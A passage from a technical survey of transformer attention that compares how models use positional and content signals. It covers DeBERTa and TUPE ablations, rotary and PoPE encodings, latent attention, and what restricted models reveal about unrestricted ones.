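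No published experiment seems to have trained a model of this strict kind. It is therefore unknown how readily the model would learn the wide route, or how it would do on indirect indexing, in which one token's content gives the position of another.

### Expressivity under a causal mask

The proof that a masked decoder can recover its positions assumes enough numerical precision to distinguish 1/t from 1/(t + 1). *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies models that round every number to a fixed, finite set of values, however long the input. These models have softmax attention, no positional encodings and a strict mask, under which each position attends only to the tokens before it.

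Li and Cotterell had already shown that such a model, used to accept or reject strings, has exactly the power of a partially ordered automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and moves between a finite number of states but can never return to a state it has left. It can check whether a string contains an a, later a b and later another a, because it can move to a new state after finding each letter and never has to go back. It can't decide whether the number of 1s is even, because that requires switching back and forth between two states.

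The same limit applies to looking up recent tokens. The automaton can record what followed the first a, since that never changes, but it can't record what followed the latest a for all input lengths. On a long enough sequence a b a c a b a c …, it runs out of new states and stays in its current one, so it can no longer register whether b or c came last. The k-hop task requires this kind of lookup, so a fixed-precision masked decoder without encodings can't solve it at every length, although it may do so up to some maximum.

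The finite number of states helps with learning. Henry and colleagues prove that if two of these models agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. That length depends on the sizes of the models, the number of different tokens and the numerical precision. If all the training strings are shorter than that, training may not distinguish the right rule from a wrong one, however many examples there are. In their experiments, with the total number of training tokens fixed, training on longer strings could be much more effective than training on more strings.

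*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) defines an idealized transformer for inputs of unlimited length and sets all its position vectors to zero. This model can express a function exactly when an idealized learner, restricted to transformers without position encodings, is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs. Gradient descent may behave differently from that learner.

All these limits apply to a model that reads its input once and answers. A model can do far more if it generates intermediate tokens and uses them as further input. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that such a model is Turing complete even with one layer, one head and no positional encodings, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough steps. The model attends only to a window of recent tokens, which normally drops its oldest token whenever a new one arrives. The proof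 also lets the window keep its oldest token at some steps, so it can grow without a fixed limit.

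## What do models that score position and content separately show?

Content-only and position-only attention each need an inefficient workaround when a task requires the other signal. Several designs keep both signals but store or score them separately, so researchers can remove one part at a time and measure how much it adds. The result depends on the kind of positional encoding, and the separation is rarely complete in practice.

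### DeBERTa's three terms

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, introduced an encoder with one vector for the content of each token and another for each distance between two tokens. When the token at position i attends to the one at position j, the score is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · a(i − j) + b(j − i) · kⱼ) / √(3d)

The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ come from the content vectors of tokens i and j. The key a(i − j) and the query b(j − i) come from the vectors for the distance between the two tokens, measured in opposite directions.

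Suppose "deep" is at position 6, "learning" is at position 7, and "learning" is the query.

- **Content–content** compares the two words and gives the same result wherever they stand.
- **Content–position** multiplies the query of "learning" by the key for "one place back", so "learning" can favour whatever comes just before it.
- **Position–content** multiplies the key of "deep" by the query for "one place ahead", so "deep" can score highly for whatever comes just after it.

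If "deep" stood 40 places back instead, only the first term would stay the same.

All layers share one table of 1,024 vectors, which covers distances of up to about 512 in each direction. No layer updates the table, but each has its own matrices for turning the vectors into queries and keys.

Ordinary attention divides its scores by √d because the dot product of two random vectors of length d typically has a size of about √d. The sum of three such products typically has a size of about √(3d), which for d = 64 is 13.9 instead of 8. Dividing by √(3d) therefore keeps the scores in their usual range. He and colleagues consider this important for stable training, especially in large models. But *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports no significant difference in accuracy among six divisors in a model with the same three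 terms.

A position–position term made from these vectors would be one number per distance, like T5's position bias. He et al. drop it because they think it adds little information. The content–position term can also replace it, because if the queries of all tokens share a component, the product of that component with a(i − j) depends only on distance.

DeBERTa adds absolute positions only after the main stack of layers, just before it predicts the words hidden during training. In the paper's example, "store" and "mall" are hidden in the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall". Both words follow "new", and their absolute positions help to tell them apart.

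### Removing one term at a time

In December 2020, a DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, above the human baseline of 89.8. It also had a convolution layer, a larger vocabulary and a new fine-tuning method, so this result does not show what the separate attention terms contributed. To measure that, He and colleagues compared smaller versions, each with one part missing. The table gives accuracy on MNLI (implication) and RACE (reading comprehension from school exams), and F1 on SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a passage).

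| Version | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeBERTa | 86.3 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| No content–position term | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| No position–content term | 86.0 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| No absolute positions at the end | 86.1 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary encoder (RoBERTa), retrained | 84.9 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

Removing either cross term from DeBERTa lowers its RACE score by more than 2 points, nearly half of its lead over the ordinary encoder. The losses on MNLI are only 0.3 and 0.4 points, no larger than the full model's range over five fine-tuning runs (86.1 to 86.5).

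When Huang and colleagues rebuilt DeBERTa, its three terms raised MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points over Shaw's method, which has the first two terms. They also raised the F1 score on an earlier version of SQuAD by 0.2 points, but lowered accuracy on sentiment by 0.6. Huang and colleagues trained for about 6 passes over the data, compared with the 40 or so they cite for BERT, so the methods might rank differently after a longer run.

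### TUPE drops both cross terms

By contrast, Ke and colleagues' factored model, TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding), drops both cross terms. One reason was that these terms looked nearly uniform across positions in a trained BERT, an earlier encoder with absolute positions.

TUPE also changes how the model treats the [CLS] token, which stands at the start of the input and represents the whole text in classification tasks. Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, which could bias [CLS] toward the first few words. TUPE therefore replaces the position scores involving [CLS] with two learned numbers, one for attention from [CLS] and one for attention to it.

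The table adds the changes one by one and gives the average GLUE score.

| Version | GLUE | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with absolute positions | 82.96 | – |
| Separate matrices for position | 83.64 | +0.68 |
| Cross terms removed | 83.81 | +0.17 |
| [CLS] freed from its position | 84.47 | +0.66 |
| A learned number added for each distance | 85.04 | +0.57 |

Removing the cross terms does no harm, but it accounts for the smallest of TUPE's gains. The first gain has two possible causes, because the version that produced it gives position its own matrices and also adds the position terms in every layer, whereas BERT adds position vectors only at the input. In DeBERTa, sharing matrices between content and position hardly changed the results, which suggests that separate matrices are not always important.

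Ke and colleagues point out that TUPE and DeBERTa tested different cross terms, which may explain why their results seem to disagree about whether cross terms matter. The terms TUPE removes link a word to an absolute position, while the ones DeBERTa keeps link it to a distance. Training inputs often start at an arbitrary point in a document, so a word such as "German" can appear anywhere from position 1 to 512, and its absolute position says little about it. Its distance from a noun is far more informative. Together, the results suggest that language models benefit from linking words to distances but not to absolute positions.

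TUPE's advantage has been hard to reproduce. When Huang and colleagues implemented it, fine-tuning diverged at the usual learning rate. The same happened with T5's distance terms, so they left both out of their main comparison.

### Why the content vectors carry position

In DeBERTa's first layer, the content vectors are plain word embeddings. From the second layer on, they are the output of earlier layers, whose attention weights depend on distance. A content–content score can therefore depend on word order even though its formula contains no position vector, as happens in the second step of an induction head.

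In DeBERTa, position information leaks into the content vectors, but content can't leak into the position vectors because they never change. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) describes a more recent encoder in which information leaks both ways. Each token has a semantic vector of 720 numbers and a separate position vector of 48. The attention score is the sum of a semantic term, an absolute-position term and a learned number for the distance between the tokens. The same attention weights then average both kinds of vector, and the MLP reads both before writing to each one separately.

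This model did about as well as ordinary encoders on standard tests. It averaged 0.78 on GLUE, compared with 0.79 for rotary encoding, and both had an F1 score of 0.86 on SQuAD, though its total width was slightly larger (768 against 720). Its heads specialized in either semantic or structural information. But in deeper layers, the position vectors of tokens from the same sentence formed clusters, so they also carried information about sentence boundaries, which depend on the words and punctuation. According to Lequeu and colleagues, this information enters through the MLP.

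### How rotary encoding mixes the two signals

Rotary encoding has no separate position term to remove. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, show how it mixes the signals by describing the query and key in each plane by a length μ and an angle φ. The plane's contribution to the score is

μ_q μ_k cos((j − i)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

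The lengths μ_q and μ_k and the angles φ_q and φ_k all come from the tokens' vectors. The lengths determine how much the plane can contribute to the attention score, and the angles shift the distance at which it contributes most.

In a plane that rotates by 10° per position, with φ_q = 0, a key with an angle of 30° scores highest three places back, where the rotation cancels its angle, and a key with an angle of 50° scores highest five places back. The distance at which the score peaks therefore changes with the word. A model could avoid this by learning the same angle for every word, but the formula doesn't require it.

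Rotary scores also mix content and position through the lengths of the query and key vectors. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) notes that the positional part of the score grows with these lengths, so a head needs large or well-aligned content vectors to strongly prefer the previous token. A separate position term added to the score can be strong even when the content term is weak.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues remove the shifting angles with PoPE (Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding). Its score is

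Σ softplus(q_c) · softplus(k_c) · cos((j − i)θ_c + δ_c)

where the sum runs over the entries c of the query and key. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) makes every entry positive, so content determines only the lengths. The offset δ_c is learned but is the same for every input. Each entry has its own frequency, so PoPE uses twice as many frequencies as rotary encoding, which needs two entries per plane.

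PoPE multiplies content and position inside each entry instead of adding a separate term for each, so it is not factored attention. This means the query can determine which distance the head attends to. Suppose all the keys have equal content, and one entry responds most two places back while another responds most five places back. A query of "2" can be large in the first entry and a query of "5" in the second, so the same head can attend two or five places back depending on the query. A factored head can't do this. However, PoPE's positional preferences still grow with the size of the content entries, as in rotary encoding.

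### Indirect indexing

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed a task that needs both signals. The model receives a string of 20 to 40 different letters, then one of those letters and a shift of up to 15 places. In

QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu, z, −3

the letter z is at position 18. Three places to the left is position 15, which holds N, so the answer is N. The model has to find z by content, then find N by its position relative to z.

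They trained models with eight layers of eight heads on a million examples. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.82% |
| Rotary, on half the channels | 28.50% |
| ALiBi, on half the heads | 27.35% |
| Rotary | 11.16% |
| Learned absolute | 10.08% |
| Sinusoidal | 1.90% |

Guessing at random among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters would be right 1.92% of the time, so the sinusoidal model learned essentially nothing. Leaving half the channels unrotated makes it easier to search by content alone, and accuracy rises from 11% to 28%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the shifting angles in the other half of the channels.

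This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not include a factored model with a freely learned score for each distance. ALiBi comes closest, but its penalty grows steadily with distance, so it can't single out the token three places back.

A factored model can do the task in at least one way. Fifteen position-only heads across two layers can give every position a copy of the 15 letters before it, each in its own slot. For a shift of −3, a content head finds z in the string and reads the third slot there, which holds N. For a shift of +3, the head finds the position whose third slot holds z and reads the letter at that position. The low scores therefore show only that the models didn't learn the task from a million examples, not that the task requires PoPE. The researchers deliberately kept the dataset small to test how efficiently the models learn.

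### Smaller gains in language modelling

PoPE's advantage on ordinary text is much smaller. The table gives perplexities on web text, including versions of PoPE with one part changed.

| Version | 124M parameters | 253M | 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 21.55 | 18.88 | 15.85 |
| PoPE | 21.33 | 18.55 | 15.45 |
| PoPE without learned offsets | 21.42 | 18.57 | – |
| PoPE with ReLU instead of softplus | 21.55 | 18.90 | – |
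| PoPE without softplus | 21.57 | 18.93 | – |

PoPE lowers perplexity by 1.0%, 1.7% and 2.5% at three increasing model sizes. These gains are probably small because predicting ordinary text requires little of the exact pointer arithmetic that the indexing task tests, or because rotary models have learned other ways to do that arithmetic.

The ablations only partly support this explanation. Without softplus, entries can be negative. A negative entry is equivalent to a positive one rotated by 180°, so content can again affect the angle. The gain over rotary encoding then disappears, even though the model still has twice as many frequencies. But the gain also disappears with ReLU, whose output is never negative and so can't shift the angle. Removing the interaction between content and position is therefore not enough to produce the gain. Softplus may do better partly because it always passes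 a gradient, while ReLU passes none when its output is zero.

In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage for PoPE in larger models, with a billion parameters, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. On books, at positions 2,000 to 4,000, the models trained with PoPE and the other positional encodings tested all had perplexities between 17.2 and 17.5, compared with 21.0 for no encoding. PoPE also processed text about 30% more slowly than rotary encoding.

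DaRoPE, the method Lévy and colleagues propose, mixes position and content further. It leaves the fast-rotating planes unchanged, but in the slow ones it replaces each token's position with a number computed partly from the token's content. At positions 8,000 to 16,000, its perplexity stayed near 19, while PoPE's rose to 42.9. This conflicts with the results of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, whose PoPE models remained stable on books at ten times their training length of 1,024 tokens. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that starting the offsets at zero was important for long texts, so a setting of this kind may explain the difference. Either way, letting content influence position did not harm the language models that Lévy and colleagues tested.

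### Split keys in Multi-head Latent Attention

DeepSeek's large language models use a partial separation, mainly to save memory. In their Multi-head Latent Attention, each layer compresses a token's vector x into a shorter vector c, from which it later reconstructs the values and part of each key. A second part of the key comes directly from x and receives a rotary encoding. The query has two matching parts, so the score is a sum:

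s = q_content · k_content + q_rotary · k_rotary

In *Through the Bottleneck* (July 2026), S, Sojitra and Chauhan examined what c contains in a model with 114 million parameters. Each head had 48 numbers for the first part and 16 for the second. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector, on both c and the full residual stream. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 12.

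| Property | Compressed vector c | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Token identity | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

S and colleagues' description of the position result as near chance, from which they conclude that c contains only content, is hard to defend. The probe chose the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7% of the time, about three and a half times the 6.25% expected from guessing. Accuracy from the residual stream was 37.2%, so the probe on c kept half of the residual stream's advantage over guessing. Even the lowest accuracy among the layers they measured, 13%, was twice chance.

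That doesn't prove that c stores position itself, because the words alone can reveal roughly where a token stands. The test passages were simple children's stories, which often begin with phrases such as "Once upon a time". Conversely, a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The perfect retention for characters is also less impressive than it looks, because most words in a story aren't characters, so a probe that always answered "no" would score well.

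The second part of the key also mixes position and content, because the layer computes it from x, which contains content, and then rotates it. Its score therefore has the same mixed form as any rotary score. Multi-head Latent Attention adds a mostly content-based term to this mixed one, so it separates position and content less strictly than TUPE does. S and colleagues studied a single training run and had no matching model with ordinary attention, so their results also can't show whether the split reduced the position information in c.

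### Decoupled rotary encodings in any-order models

Separating position from content raises a different problem for models that generate tokens in random order. The model's input must include the position to fill next but not the token that belongs there. A common solution is two-stream attention, which keeps one set of vectors for the tokens generated so far and another for the position to predict.

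Pynadath and Zhang tested a simpler alternative called Decoupled RoPE in *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (February 2026). It rotates each key by its own token's position but each query by the position of the next token to predict. Suppose the model is generating "The orange cat was very fluffy" and has just produced "very", at position 5. If the next token to predict is "orange", at position 2, Decoupled RoPE rotates the query by 2, so it scores "cat", at position 3, as one place after the target.

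The models had 8 million parameters and were trained on text split into characters. With sequences of 128 characters, Decoupled RoPE produced valid and varied words about as well as masked diffusion, a method that fills in hidden tokens using context from both sides. With 1,024 characters, Decoupled RoPE did clearly worse.

Pynadath and Zhang conclude that giving the model the target position is not enough. In their view, each vector serves two purposes. To predict "orange", it should draw on words near the target. To summarize the text for later steps, it should draw on the most recently generated token, whose vector was computed from the most context. In left-to-right generation, that token is next to the target, but in random-order generation the two get farther apart as sequences get longer.

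The results fit this account but don't test it directly, because Pynadath and Zhang did not train a two-stream model. Masked diffusion also lets tokens attend in both directions, which Decoupled RoPE does not, and this difference may explain some of the gap. The method changes only the position used to rotate the query, so content can still shift the preferred distance, as in any rotary score.

### What can removing a term show about a task?

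Removing a term before training shows how much it adds to what the rest of the model can learn. If two terms can replace each other, removing either one may do little harm even though removing both would do severe harm. In DeBERTa, He and colleagues removed the cross terms only one at a time, and neither was essential. But an ordinary encoder does need some positional information. When Huang and colleagues removed all of it, the training loss stayed around 5.8 instead of falling to about 1.4.

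Removing a term from a trained model's attention scores has another problem when content and position vectors are added at the input. The model receives only their sum, so subtracting a vector from every content vector and adding it to every position vector changes nothing the model computes. In the three-token example at the start, shifting (1, 0) this way leaves the unrestricted scores for A B C at 3, 3 and 2. But C's content vector becomes (0, 0), so the content-only scores change from 2, 0 and 1 to 0, 0 and 0. An ablation that keeps only the content–content term would show a clear preference for A before the shift and none after it. Training settles on one way to split the sum between content and position, but nothing in the task favours that split over the others.

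Even a large, repeatable drop in performance reflects the model's architecture as well as the task. The drop on RACE shows that DeBERTa learned reading comprehension better when its attention scores could link words to distances directly. It doesn't show that reading comprehension requires such scores, because other parts of a model can sometimes make the same link. For example, a model can follow the instruction "go back two places" without a cross term if three position-only heads fetch the tokens one, two and three places back and the MLP keeps the right one.

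## What does a restricted model's success show about an unrestricted one?

Most transformers in use have unrestricted attention, so results from restricted models are more useful if they also apply to ordinary ones. When a position-only model learns to sort, for example, the conclusion that an ordinary transformer also sorts by position combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

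### Four claims

The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse. Each has a counterpart with position and content exchanged.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Some model can do the task with position-only scores | Hand-built weights that work, or a trained model that succeeds |
| Necessity | No model of a given design and size can do the task without content-based scores | A proof that covers every setting of the weights |
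| Learnability | Training finds a position-only solution | Successful training runs, for a given design and dataset |
| Use | An unrestricted model trained on the task relies on position alone in its scores | Tests of the unrestricted model |

If a position-only model succeeds at a task, then position-based scores are sufficient for that task and content-based scores are unnecessary, at least in models of the same design and size. If the model learned the task by training, its success also shows that such a solution can be learned in that setting, though this may not hold for another dataset or a deeper model. The result doesn't show that an unrestricted model would solve the task the same way, because the restricted model had no content-based scores to use.

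Either signal alone can be enough for the same task. If each key shares a position with its value, one content-only head can look up a key, and so can two unmasked position-only layers with an MLP. Neither signal is then necessary, so the task alone doesn't determine which one an unrestricted model will use.

### Switching off scores in a trained parser

Kitaev and Klein's parser shows how much the evidence that one kind of attention score is sufficient can differ from the evidence that a trained model uses it. Training with position-only scores lowered F1 by 0.27, so these scores were nearly sufficient. To test what a trained parser relied on, Kitaev and Klein set the content or position scores to zero in some or all of the eight layers of the trained factored version.

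| Layers with content scores | Layers with position scores | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 93.15 | – |
| Last 6 | All | 92.90 | 0.25 |
| Last 4 | All | 92.82 | 0.33 |
| First 6 | All | 92.42 | 0.73 |
| First 4 | All | 91.77 | 1.38 |
| None | All | 90.84 | 2.31 |
| All | None | 72.45 | 20.70 |

The parser with both kinds of score lost 2.31 points without its content scores, so it used content more than the training result alone might have suggested. It depended far more on its position scores. Without them it fell to 72.45, though that doesn't show how well a parser would do if it trained without position scores from the start.

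The drops of 0.27 and 2.31 points are measured from different baselines, so comparing the final parsing scores is slightly better. The parser trained without content-based attention reached 92.40, which is 1.56 points higher than the factored parser after its content-based attention was removed. But the factored parser also splits its values and feed-forward layers, which may affect how much its score drops when that attention is removed.

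A small example shows why retraining helps. Suppose a head gives one important word a content score of 4 and nine other words a score of 0, with equal position scores. The important word gets a weight of 0.86. If we zero the content scores of the finished model, every word gets a weight of 0.1, and the later layers receive a blend unlike any they received in training. A parser trained without content scores never learns to depend on such a head. It can instead learn positional heads that fetch several nearby words separately, and an MLP that selects the important one.

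The ablations of individual layers also show that parts of the model can replace one another. Removing content scores from the first four layers reduces performance by 0.33 points, and removing them from the last four reduces it by 1.38. Removing them from all eight reduces it by 2.31, more than the 1.71 total of the separate losses, so each half partly makes up for missing content scores in the other. The figure for the last four layers may also be too low, because the first four still mix positions according to the words, so the position scores in later layers can depend indirectly on content.

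A second ablation of the same parser shows that a drop can partly reflect a model's habits. When Kitaev and Klein prevented words from attending more than five places away, F1 fell from 93.15 to 81.65. They noticed that some heads almost always attended to the start token, perhaps to pool information about the sentence or because they had found nothing relevant. Exempting the first two and last two tokens from the limit raised F1 to 89.82, recovering 71% of the loss. Most of the damage therefore came from cutting off a few particular tokens. (Those tokens can also relay information between distant words, so some of this access may be useful for parsing itself.)

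### Unrestricted models can learn a different solution

An unrestricted model can in principle sort numbers using the same fixed attention weights as a position-only model. But when Back de Luca and colleagues trained an unrestricted model to sort, it learned attention weights that varied with the size of the numbers.

Nothing in the training data discouraged this. Both models had low errors on numbers in the training range, so the difference mattered only outside it. The restriction changed which solution training found. That is a reason to impose it, but it also makes the restricted model a poor guide to what the unrestricted one does.

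In a simpler example from 2026, Urrutia and colleagues trained models to follow instructions such as "go back two places". The models had twelve layers with one head each, and the longest chains had four steps. Once the answer had reached the last position, the remaining layers only had to preserve it. A head can do this positionally, by always attending to its own position, or symbolically, by attending to a token with matching content. Either method is enough, but the trained models used symbolic heads, which the researchers could establish only by measuring the heads' behaviour.

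In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. One model had ordinary attention, and the other was restricted to constant attention, a form of static attention. Both learned embeddings that placed the numbers around circles, but the researchers concluded that the models used different algorithms.

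The ordinary model added the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other, which attention can do because a score computed from one token multiplies the value of another. Constant attention can't do this, so the model with constant attention used the average of the two embeddings. On a clock face, every pair that adds up to 6, such as 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, has its midpoint on the line between 3 and 9. The model can therefore find a pair's sum from the line its midpoint is on.

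Averaging fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, although the sums are 8 and 10. The constant-attention model used several circles with the numbers in different orders, which partly made up for this. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary model reached 100% with three.

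Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the conclusion. They grouped all the neurons belonging to each learned representation and compared the groups' shapes across hundreds of circuits. In their analysis, models with uniform attention and models with trainable attention implement the same algorithm, using geometrically and topologically equivalent representations.

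The disagreement may partly concern what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues relied heavily on the models' outputs. On each isolated circle, the averaging formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's outputs, and the formula that adds angles explained about 75%. Similar internal shapes don't necessarily rule out such a difference. Equal accuracy is not enough to show that two models work alike, since researchers who examine both models can still disagree about whether they do.

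### Content can matter without affecting the scores

A position-only model's success on a task also doesn't show that the task depends mainly on position. Position-only models learned Back de Luca and colleagues' mixed task, which requires matching categories by content, because their MLPs can do the matching.

A position-only parser likewise still receives every word through the value path. Its 0.27 F1 drop therefore measures the benefit of letting content direct attention as well. Most of what the parser learns from the words may be unaffected.

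This is compatible with Urrutia and colleagues' theorem that a purely positional head can't perform their retrieval operation, in which a token finds an earlier pair with a matching letter. The theorem concerns a single attention layer without an activation function, and as the broadcast lookup showed, another layer and an MLP can get around such a limit.

### Three explanations for a failure

When a restricted model fails, it may have too few layers, training may have missed a good solution, or the task may require the signal (position or content) that the model's attention scores leave out. For example, it is hard to tell which explanation applies to the position-only models that did poorly on the k-hop task.

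Lack of depth is a plausible explanation, because some of the models had fewer layers than the number Back de Luca and colleagues' theorem shows is sufficient, and adding layers improved the results. But each new layer also adds attention heads and an MLP, and may make good weights easier to find, so the improvement doesn't show that depth alone was the problem.

The claim that the task requires content-based scores is hard to defend without a limit on the model's size. Even with a causal mask, enough positional heads could bring all the earlier letters to the current position, and a large enough MLP could then follow the chain. For 30 letters from an alphabet of five, a simple lookup table would need about 10²¹ entries, though a better-designed network might need far fewer units. The task may therefore require content-based scores only when the model is small.

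Back de Luca and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that good weights exist but are hard to find. They cite several training runs that all gave poor results on unfamiliar letters. But a model that fits its training data perfectly can also generalize badly, and unrestricted models failed the same test.

### Why success is still evidence about the task

Restricted models are still informative despite these examples. Back de Luca and colleagues appeal to algorithmic alignment to explain their results. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced this idea in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* to explain why networks that can express the same functions differ so much in how well they learn them.

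Suppose a network has n modules, such as small MLPs, and computes the right answer when each module performs one step of an algorithm. If the hardest step takes C examples to learn, the alignment value is n × C, and a lower value means better alignment. With four modules and a hardest step that takes 1,000 examples, the value is 4,000. Under simplifying assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that the network can learn the whole task from n × C examples, with an error larger by only a constant factor.

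Their main example is finding the shortest path between two points. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the best known distance to each point, using the distances to its neighbours. A graph neural network already repeats a step of this form, so its MLP only has to learn the update rule, whereas a plain MLP would have to learn the entire loop.

Xu and colleagues tuned each network until it fitted its training set perfectly before comparing them. Any differences in test accuracy therefore had to come from generalization, which rules out two of the explanations that are still possible for the k-hop task. In one test, the networks had to give the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. A plain MLP scored 9%, while Deep Sets, which processes each object separately and adds up the results, scored 96%.

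The plain MLP also achieved perfect accuracy when the treasures were sorted by value, because sorting reduced the task to a single subtraction. Deep Sets scored only 21% on finding the colours of the two treasures farthest apart, which requires comparing pairs. Graph neural networks, which compare pairs, scored above 90%.

If a position-only model learns to sort from a modest number of examples, that is evidence that sorting has an efficient solution in which attention scores depend only on position. The evidence is stronger if the model also outperforms an unrestricted one on new data. This is evidence of more than the existence of a solution, which even a very inefficient construction would prove.

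A small drop in performance under restriction is also evidence. A position-only parser came within 0.27 F1 of an ordinary one, which would be surprising if parsing depended heavily on content-based routing. The result limits how much such routing added to that design with that training set, though the limit may not hold for other designs, such as the factored parser.

A restricted model's success can also make it more likely that an unrestricted model uses the same kind of solution. An unrestricted model won't learn a positional solution that is too hard for training to find, and a position-only model's success shows that training can find one. But the unrestricted model can also learn other solutions, and one of them may be easier to find.

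The formal theory supports restricted attention less than the general idea does. The theorem assumes that the modules train one after another, with the correct intermediate answers as labels, whereas Back de Luca and colleagues trained whole models on the final answers. A position-only model also has to learn its routes, while the theorem counts only the MLP modules' steps. The theorem also covers only new examples from the training distribution, so it can't explain good performance on much larger numbers.

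Alignment also doesn't show which algorithm a successful model uses. In Xu and colleagues' shortest-path test, Bellman–Ford needed seven iterations, but a graph network scored 94% with four and 95% with seven. They explain this by alignment with a faster version of the algorithm. Similarly, the position-only models that learned to sort eight numbers had too few layers to run odd-even sorting at one round per layer.

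### When the amount of data decides

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analyse a case where the best solution to the same task changes with the amount of training data. Their model is simple enough that they can calculate its training and test errors when the data have many dimensions.

The task is to reproduce a target that mixes two tokens. Part of the mixing is fixed, with each position taking 60% from its own token and 40% from the other. The rest depends on the tokens' content. The fixed part's share is ω, so the task is entirely positional when ω = 1 and entirely content-based when ω = 0. The learner is a single attention layer whose input is the sum of content and position vectors, so it can use either signal.

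In one solution, the positional one, the learned weights line up with the position vectors. In the other, which Cui and colleagues call semantic, they line up with the direction that determines the content-based part of the target. The positional solution has the lower training loss when the number of training examples divided by the length of the token vectors is below a threshold, and the semantic solution does when it is above. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a larger fixed part makes the content signal harder to detect.

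Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional layer, which learns one fixed table of mixing weights. As the amount of data grows, this table approaches the target's average attention pattern, the best a fixed table can do. In their main example, where ω = 0.3, the positional layer has a lower test error than the unrestricted one when data are scarce. In all the settings they tried, the unrestricted layer overtook it only at or above the threshold for switching to content.

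If a position-only model succeeds on a small dataset, an unrestricted model trained on the same data might also rely on position, but it might not if trained on more data. The restricted model's success also doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. A purely positional layer can outperform an unrestricted layer even when the unrestricted layer's best solution is positional.

The calculation identifies the solution with the lowest training loss, but gradient descent may not reach it. To reach each solution in their experiments, Cui and colleagues started training near it. For the semantic solution, they started from the target's weights, which aren't available in real training. From random starting weights, training could reach either solution or get stuck in a third. The model also has just one layer, and its query and key matrices are identical, so the sharp threshold may not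 carry over to large transformers.

### Testing the unrestricted model directly

Direct tests of whether an unrestricted model uses position or content have to separate the two, because either can produce the same attention pattern. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied heads that seem to help language models interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one head directed an average of 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the clarifying word.

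In the original sentences, the clue always came immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern as one that searches for relevant content. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted phrases such as "kind of" between the two words. In other sentences, they changed the clue's part of speech, for example by using a verb. The heads in the small model were highly sensitive to these changes, while several heads in a model with 410 million parameters were much less sensitive.

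Switching off the identified heads made both models worse at telling meanings apart, especially the small one. This shows that the models used these heads, but only the altered sentences could show whether position or content directed the heads' attention.

In 2025, Urrutia and colleagues turned their definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour into scores that apply to any head. They swap two blocks of text in a prompt and measure how closely the attention weights stay in place or move with the text. One prompt lists the favourite colours of 256 people and ends with a question about one person.

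The researchers applied the measure to language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which all use rotary encoding. Symbolic heads mostly relied on planes that rotate slowly, so that a token's position hardly changes its score, while positional heads relied on moderately fast ones. In small models trained on purely positional or purely symbolic tasks, the researchers could raise or lower accuracy by controlling which rotation speeds a head could use. This is stronger evidence that rotation speed affects behaviour than a correlation between the two would be.

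In 2026 experiments, Urrutia and colleagues followed these scores throughout training on two tasks with the same chain structure. In one, numbers specify how many places to go back. In the other, each step leads to an earlier pair with a matching letter. Accuracy peaked when the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The model used both types of head on the number task and only symbolic heads on the letter task.

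Knowing which type of attention a model uses can help predict how it will handle longer inputs. When sequences were lengthened with tokens irrelevant to the answer, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model barely worked on longer sequences.

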